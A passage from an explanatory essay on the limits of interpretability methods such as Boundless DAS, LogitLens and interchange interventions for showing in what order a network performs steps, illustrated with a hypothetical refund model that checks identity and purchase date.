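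The layers do impose some order. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a partial order on the network's neurons, since each layer uses the output of the one before. But the network can compute both checks in parallel within a layer. It could also finish the identity check in layer 10 and the date check in layer 20 without using the identity result in the date check. Changing the identity result would then not affect the date result, even though the identity check finished first. The causal model that evaluates both checks would describe this network better than the identity-first model.

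Evidence suggests that models carry out some steps in sequence across layers. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 15 two-step tasks. In one task, the model had to give a word's opposite and capitalize it, so "fast" became "Slow". Each prompt had five examples of inputs and final answers, without the intermediate step.

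One experiment blocked the model's access to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. When the block began at an early layer, the model failed. When it began somewhat later, the model often completed only one of the two steps, and when it began later still, the model gave the full answer. The model therefore seems to pick up the rules for the two steps at different depths.

Next, they averaged the model's internal state over many two-step prompts and inserted the average into prompts that asked for one of the steps without giving examples. Across six tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered an average of 66% of the accuracy that examples would have added. For the opposite-and-capital task, the figure was 92% for finding the opposite but only 24% for capitalising.

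These two experiments concern how the model learns what to do. Yang and colleagues used LogitLens to see when the model carries out each step. LogitLens converts the state at each layer into the words the model would predict from it. The intermediate answer was strongest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later.

This is good evidence of a sequence, but in these tasks one step uses the result of another. The model can't translate a country's name into French until it has worked out which country the question is about. By contrast, a refund model can compare a date with a deadline without first verifying the customer's identity. Yang and colleagues also repeated the first experiment on complex real-world instructions and got similar results, but the experiment showed when the model took in each instruction, which may not match the order in which a model tests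 conditions.

LogitLens could show that a model represents the identity result in an earlier layer than the date result, but not that the date result depends on the identity result. To test for dependence, researchers would have to change the identity result in one layer and see whether the date result changes in later ones.

### More than one algorithm may fit

Even a perfect score for the identity-first model might not rule out its rivals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is true. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search thoroughly. They tried two algorithms and found that both could be matched to the network's neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 ways altogether.

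They then repeated the search with other networks and more algorithms. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Networks trained to compute several logical functions at once had fewer matches, though the decline levelled off after four functions.

Larger models might not have this problem, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 different sub-networks in its last few layers that could each do what those layers do.

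They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. An explanation that predicts a model's behaviour and helps people control it may be useful even if another would work just as well. A shop that only wants to predict refusals could accept either order, but an auditor who asks whether the model verified identity before considering the date would need to know which order it used, because the two explanations give opposite answers.

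The auditor's obvious precaution is to fit the identity-first, date-first and evaluate-both models with equal effort and report all three scores. Results from networks with several functions suggest that it may also help to ask the language model for a reason as well as a verdict. An explanation would then have to account for both outputs, which may rule out some of the alternatives.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stricter standard under which each rule in the causal model must correspond to a part of the network that implements it. An identity-first explanation would have to predict the answers after interventions and also locate the part of the network that makes the date result depend on the identity result. They leave open how often explanations can meet this standard.

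### Maps that can fit anything

Boundless DAS looks for variables by rotating the network's state. A rotation is a linear map, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Networks may not store every result so simply, which is a reason to allow more complicated maps. However, Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, almost any algorithm can be made to fit almost any network that performs the task.

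The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps all the information about the input, and that some state at each layer leads to each possible answer. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order. If a layer keeps all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated map can effectively look up which input the network received and substitute a state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

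The identity-first and date-first models give the same verdicts in ordinary runs, so both would perfectly fit a network that meets these conditions, each with its own map. The swaps between Ana, Ben and Cara don't avoid this problem, because the map determines what the tester copies as "the date result".

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. With flexible maps, they matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models with random parameters, with 100% accuracy. With linear maps, the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained.

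The choice of map can also affect which layer a result seems to appear in. In another experiment, a small network took two pairs of items and decided whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. This requires two independent comparisons, like the two refund checks. Accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, as if the comparison results were no longer there, but was nearly perfect in every layer with flexible maps. If the date result seems to appear several layers after the identity result, the delay could therefore come from the map rather than the network.

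One reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues think this is reasonable if there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant results linearly, but they found no formal justification for assuming that networks do so in general. Another reply is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. When they trained their maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with another, accuracy was low.

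Wu and colleagues used similar controls. On a model with random parameters, Boundless DAS scored as high as 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer. That score dropped to zero when they changed the bounds or the wording, whereas Alpaca's scores stayed high. A test of the refund model should therefore include a random network, along with new customers, different refund windows and reworded manuals.

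### States the model never reaches by itself

Interventions can also mislead by putting a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) imagine a network whose ordinary states all lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle even though both original points are on its edge. The researchers also found that three common kinds of intervention, including Boundless DAS applied to the price task, produce states that differ from the model's ordinary ones.

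An intervention can put a network in a state that ordinary inputs don't produce. This doesn't undermine a claim about the model's answers if later layers ignore the difference, but the unusual state may activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which one neuron was inactive for every ordinary input. For one of the inputs they tested, the intervention activated this neuron, which alone produced the answer that the researchers' explanation predicted. The test seemed to confirm the explanation, even though the answer came through a route that the network never otherwise uses.

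The side effects may not show up immediately. In an extension of the example, the altered state produced the expected answer in some contexts and a completely different one in others, so a tester who tried only the first kind would have missed the problem.

To make the altered states more realistic, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the search for a rotation. The penalty pulls each altered state towards the average of ordinary states that have the intended combination of results. In the price task, a small penalty made the altered states more realistic without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that the penalty reduces the risk of activating unused parts of the network but doesn't eliminate it.

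The penalty has a more basic problem in tests of order, because some of the combinations never occur in ordinary runs. In a system that checks identity first, a customer who fails that check has no date result. If a tester sets the date result to "pass" anyway, there are no ordinary states to average, because none combine a failed identity check with a passed date check. The same is true of Ana's run after it receives Ben's "not run", because a customer who passes the identity check in this system always has a date result.

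In every test above where the verdict differs between the two orders, at least one order has this problem. The tester can avoid it by taking a customer who passes both checks and setting the identity result to "fail". If identity comes first, the date result changes to "not run", as it would for any customer who fails the identity check. If the date comes first, the date result stays "pass", as it would for any customer with a recent purchase and a failed identity check. But the verdict and the reason are the same in both cases, so the tester has to read the date result from inside the network.
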